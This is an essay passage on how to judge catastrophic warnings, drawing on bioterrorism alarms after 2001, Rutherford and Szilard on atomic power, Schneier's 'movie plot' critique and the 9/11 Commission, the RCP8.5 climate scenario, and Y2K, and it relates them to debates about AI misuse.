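In January 2005 Bill Frist, a doctor and the Republican majority leader of the US Senate, said that an "inevitable bio-terror attack" would come within ten years. He wanted a research effort that "even dwarfs the Manhattan Project", according to *Bioweapons* in Issues in Science and Technology. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher, thought the alarm was far out of proportion. When another expert called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet, Leitenberg said "No. Absolutely not", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006).

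Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, described how the alarm had grown. He wrote that between 1995 and 2000, people who gave warnings counted hoaxes as biological incidents, made predictions that nobody could check and greatly exaggerated the likely consequences. They also began to call everything "bioterrorism", which made it easy to credit terrorists with abilities that only states had shown.

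He also found inflated assumptions in the exercises officials used to rehearse for an attack. In a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, each person with smallpox infected ten others, although the historical average was three. After five rounds of unchecked spread, one case leads to 100,000 new cases at the higher rate and 243 at the lower. Leitenberg complained that such rates made it nearly impossible for the players to contain the outbreak. An exercise meant to find weak points in a hospital system can reasonably be harsher than reality, but then its death toll can't be used to estimate what terrorists could do.

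Frist's ten years ended in January 2015. The only biological attacks from that decade in the record described earlier were the toxin letters of 2013, which killed nobody. They arguably fulfil the literal wording of his prediction, but they were nothing like the "greatest existential threat" he had in mind. A decade without a major attack shows that "inevitable" was wrong. It is much weaker evidence about how large the risk was, because such a decade is only about 2.6 times as likely at a yearly chance of 1% as at 10%.

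Leitenberg had better evidence than the absence of later attacks. Declassified documents indicated that al-Qaeda had spent years trying to develop biological weapons and had apparently not reached the stage of laboratory work when US forces arrived in Afghanistan. The documents are direct evidence of al-Qaeda's ability, whereas an absence of attacks could also result from luck or prevention. The United States appropriated almost $30 billion for biodefence in four years, and nobody can say with confidence what that spending deterred.

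Gerald Epstein, a science policy specialist, made the best reply at the time. He told Congress in 2005 that defences take years to build, so what terrorists could do then mattered less than the spread of biotechnology, which would "inevitably" put weapons within their reach. Smith and Naam now make nearly the same argument about AI. Leitenberg answered that "inevitably" is a longer time than "several" years. Twenty-one years later, Epstein could still turn out to be right, but only because he gave no date, and a government can't set a budget based on a warning without one.

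Leitenberg's own comparison holds up fairly well. He objected that the government's main medical research agency was to get $1.76 billion for biodefence research while it spent $120 million on influenza. His argument relied partly on the bird flu pandemic that health officials feared in 2005, which also did not arrive in the following decade. But COVID later killed millions of people, and even those who believe it escaped from a laboratory seldom call it terrorism.

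He thought that exaggeration wasted money and did harm by advertising biological weapons to people who might want them. It could also direct attention to the wrong attack. The director of the World Trade Center said that before September 2001 security people had told him the threat was chemical and biological. He bought protective suits for his staff.

### Moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The first reactor ran nine years later, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945. Leo Szilard took Rutherford's remark as a challenge, and both Esvelt and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, use him as a precedent for AI.

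The eminent expert in this story may have been making a narrower claim than the one people usually say he got badly wrong. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out that he was discussing one experimental method, which was a hopeless source of power. Reports of his words differ. In one, he limits the claim to the means and knowledge of the day, while in another he doubts that scientists will ever control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

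Backreaction also quotes the historian John Jenkin, who suspects that Rutherford foresaw a devastating weapon and deliberately played the prospect down. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford would be a better precedent for Esvelt than Szilard is, because he would have publicly denied a danger that worried him rather than just keeping quiet about it. But relying on this precedent would be risky, because someone who treats confident dismissals as possible signs of hidden fear can't learn anything from what sceptics say.

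Szilard's idea was also much less complete in 1933 than the story implies. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that the patent Szilard filed the following year described neither a bomb nor, really, a reactor. It lacked nuclear fission, which scientists discovered only in late 1938, and relied on wrong assumptions instead. Wellerstein doesn't blame anyone for failing to take Szilard seriously before then. Within weeks of the discovery, dismissing the idea was no longer reasonable, and Szilard was ready because he had already thought through what would follow. A far-fetched scenario can be useful if it identifies the missing step, so that people know which discovery should change their minds. In Wilke's case against the supervirus, that would be evidence that the trade-off between lethality and spread can be broken.

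In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret. His colleague Isidor Rabi took the message to Enrico Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi objected that this left out the harm, since 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Smith's estimate of the chance that civilisation will collapse is also 10%, but Fermi was estimating the result of an experiment that physicists could do within months, and they soon had the answer.

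Szilard was also influenced by H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. When he read it in 1932, he regarded it as only fiction. But he remembered it when he applied for his patent, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The novel had shown him what would be at stake if a bomb worked, although it was not evidence that one would.

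### Movie plots and the failure of imagination

In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the security specialist Bruce Schneier made the classic case against planning around vivid stories. He complained that officials defend against whatever plot currently grips them, such as anthrax from crop dusters or poison in the milk supply. This works only if they guess right. If a government spends billions protecting subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. He would spend more on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is.

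The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination" (executive summary, excerpted by OnTheIssues). Some people inferred that the government needed more imagination, and the Department of Homeland Security invited science fiction writers to think up attacks. Schneier called the exercise embarrassing. He blamed the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks on poor coordination within the FBI and lucky breaks for the attackers, and warned in a column quoted by Boing Boing (2009) that more imagination produces more movie plots and more fear.

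The inquiry's full account is closer to Schneier's view than its slogan is. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) describes a suicide hijacking as "imaginable, and imagined". Aviation analysts had considered one in 1999 and judged it unlikely, because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners had considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashes into the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because it distracted from the main exercise and partly because they thought it too unrealistic.

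The September 11 attacks are a strong precedent for taking far-fetched scenarios seriously. But Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, testified that there had been at least tens of thousands of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists, and that a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among them. It was easy to pick out only in hindsight. The 9/11 Commission thought the hard part was testing such scenarios and turning them into action. It recommended working out which signs would precede the most dangerous attacks, then collecting intelligence on those signs. Schneier also wanted more intelligence, but the Commission proposed using scenarios to decide what to look for.

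The Commission also quotes a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who made the typical-case argument months before the attacks. He wrote that labels such as "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism did not describe most of the terrorism the United States was likely to face, or most of its costs. At the time, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. After the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, his claim remained true of most terrorism but not of most of its costs.

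### When a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have long argued about the opposite error of presenting a worst case as typical. RCP8.5 is a hypothetical pathway for greenhouse gases that researchers developed in 2011 for experiments with climate models. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, it would warm the world to nearly 5°C above preindustrial temperatures by 2100.

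*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that RCP8.5 came from around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy, and assumed a fivefold rise in coal use. The energy modellers who develop such scenarios and the climate scientists who use them communicated badly, and many people came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the most likely future if nobody acted.

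Hausfather and Peters had objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann disagreed with them in a post titled *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, set out new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. It said the highest emission levels "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends. Donald Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

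Trump treated a stress test as a failed forecast, but others had already used it as a forecast. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, defends high-end scenarios but concedes that banks and consultants used model projections as if they were predictions. He argues that strong forcing makes a model's response easier to measure. The last major assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needed averages for a world 3°C or 4°C warmer, and only the successor to RCP8.5 had enough model runs that reached those temperatures. Roger Pielke Jr., one of the scenario's most persistent critics, replied to Schmidt that he too accepts extreme scenarios for exploration, though the two disagree about how much harm came from labelling them as forecasts.

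Measuring progress against an exaggerated danger makes the progress look greater than it was. Hausfather and colleagues put expected warming by 2100 at about 2.8°C under current policies, compared with an average of about 3.5°C in the older scenarios without climate policy. Policy and technology have therefore plausibly prevented about 0.7°C of warming. Someone who took RCP8.5 as the starting point would put the figure at 1.7°C.

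The effect on the public is much less certain. Scientific American reported a concern that unreasonable scenarios could make climate targets look less achievable than they are. Thomas Fuller, a reader of Schmidt's post, proposed a toast to RCP8.5 for alerting people in time. Both are plausible guesses about how people react to fear, but neither was supported by measurements.

Extreme warming remains possible without this scenario. The climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate, so Hausfather and colleagues still give about a 2% chance of 4°C or more by 2100 under current policies. Showing that the world won't burn five times as much coal rules out only one route to extreme warming, much as refuting Smith's teenager example rules out only one route to an epidemic. Van Vuuren and colleagues now separate a "high" scenario, meant to be as high as plausible, from a "medium" one based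 on current policy. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and attach no probabilities, but the labels should make the two scenarios harder to confuse.

### Choosing the precedent

Prevention can make it impossible to tell, even afterwards, whether a warning was right. In the late 1990s engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the Y2K bug had been a false alarm. Countries that prepared less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but those countries depended less on computers and used software that others had already fixed.

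Past warnings look less accurate than they were when prevention succeeds, and more accurate when people mostly remember the ones that came true. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, and 40 describe disasters that would happen if nobody acted. Prevention stops 30 of these disasters and the other ten happen. Someone who counts only the disasters that happened will think 1% of the warnings were right, when the true figure is 4%. Now suppose people remember nine of the ten warnings that came true, because disasters make good stories, and only one in a hundred of the rest. They will remember about ten warnings that didn't come true, so they will think experts are right nearly half the time.

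There are enough past cases for both sides to find a precedent. Mauroni calls Leitenberg's 2005 critique "still pertinent today", while Esvelt cites Szilard instead. In *Regulate or die!* (2026), the historian Mark Honigsbaum recalls that new technologies have inspired visions of Armageddon before, but adds that the absence of a biological disaster so far doesn't mean there won't be one. Each precedent can show that a mistake is possible, but not how common it is.

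To estimate how often such warnings come true, someone would have to draw them at random from old newspapers, hearings and scientific journals before looking up what happened. The sample would include warnings that nobody mocked and warnings that everyone has forgotten. For each one, it would record the deadline, the predicted scale, the replies from experts and whatever people did to prevent the harm. The estimate would still depend on which category of warnings was sampled. AI misuse belongs partly to "scares about new technology", a large category full of false alarms, and partly to "weapons that physicists privately thought possible", a tiny one that includes the atomic bomb.

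Schneier's *Essays in the Category "Terrorism"* describes a report by G. R. Dalziel on every confirmed case of malicious food contamination since 1950, 365 in all. About 72% happened at the end of the supply chain, in the home, where the poisoner was typically a friend, relative, neighbour or co-worker. This is good evidence about the typical case, and it suggests that a terrorist poisoning the milk supply is an unrepresentative example. But because the report covers attacks and not warnings, it doesn't show how often people who warned of larger attacks were right. People debating AI misuse mostly argue from a few favourite cases instead of a comparable list of warnings.

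Even a perfect list of past warnings couldn't test Smith's largest claim, because anyone compiling it would be living in a civilisation that had survived everything the warnings described.
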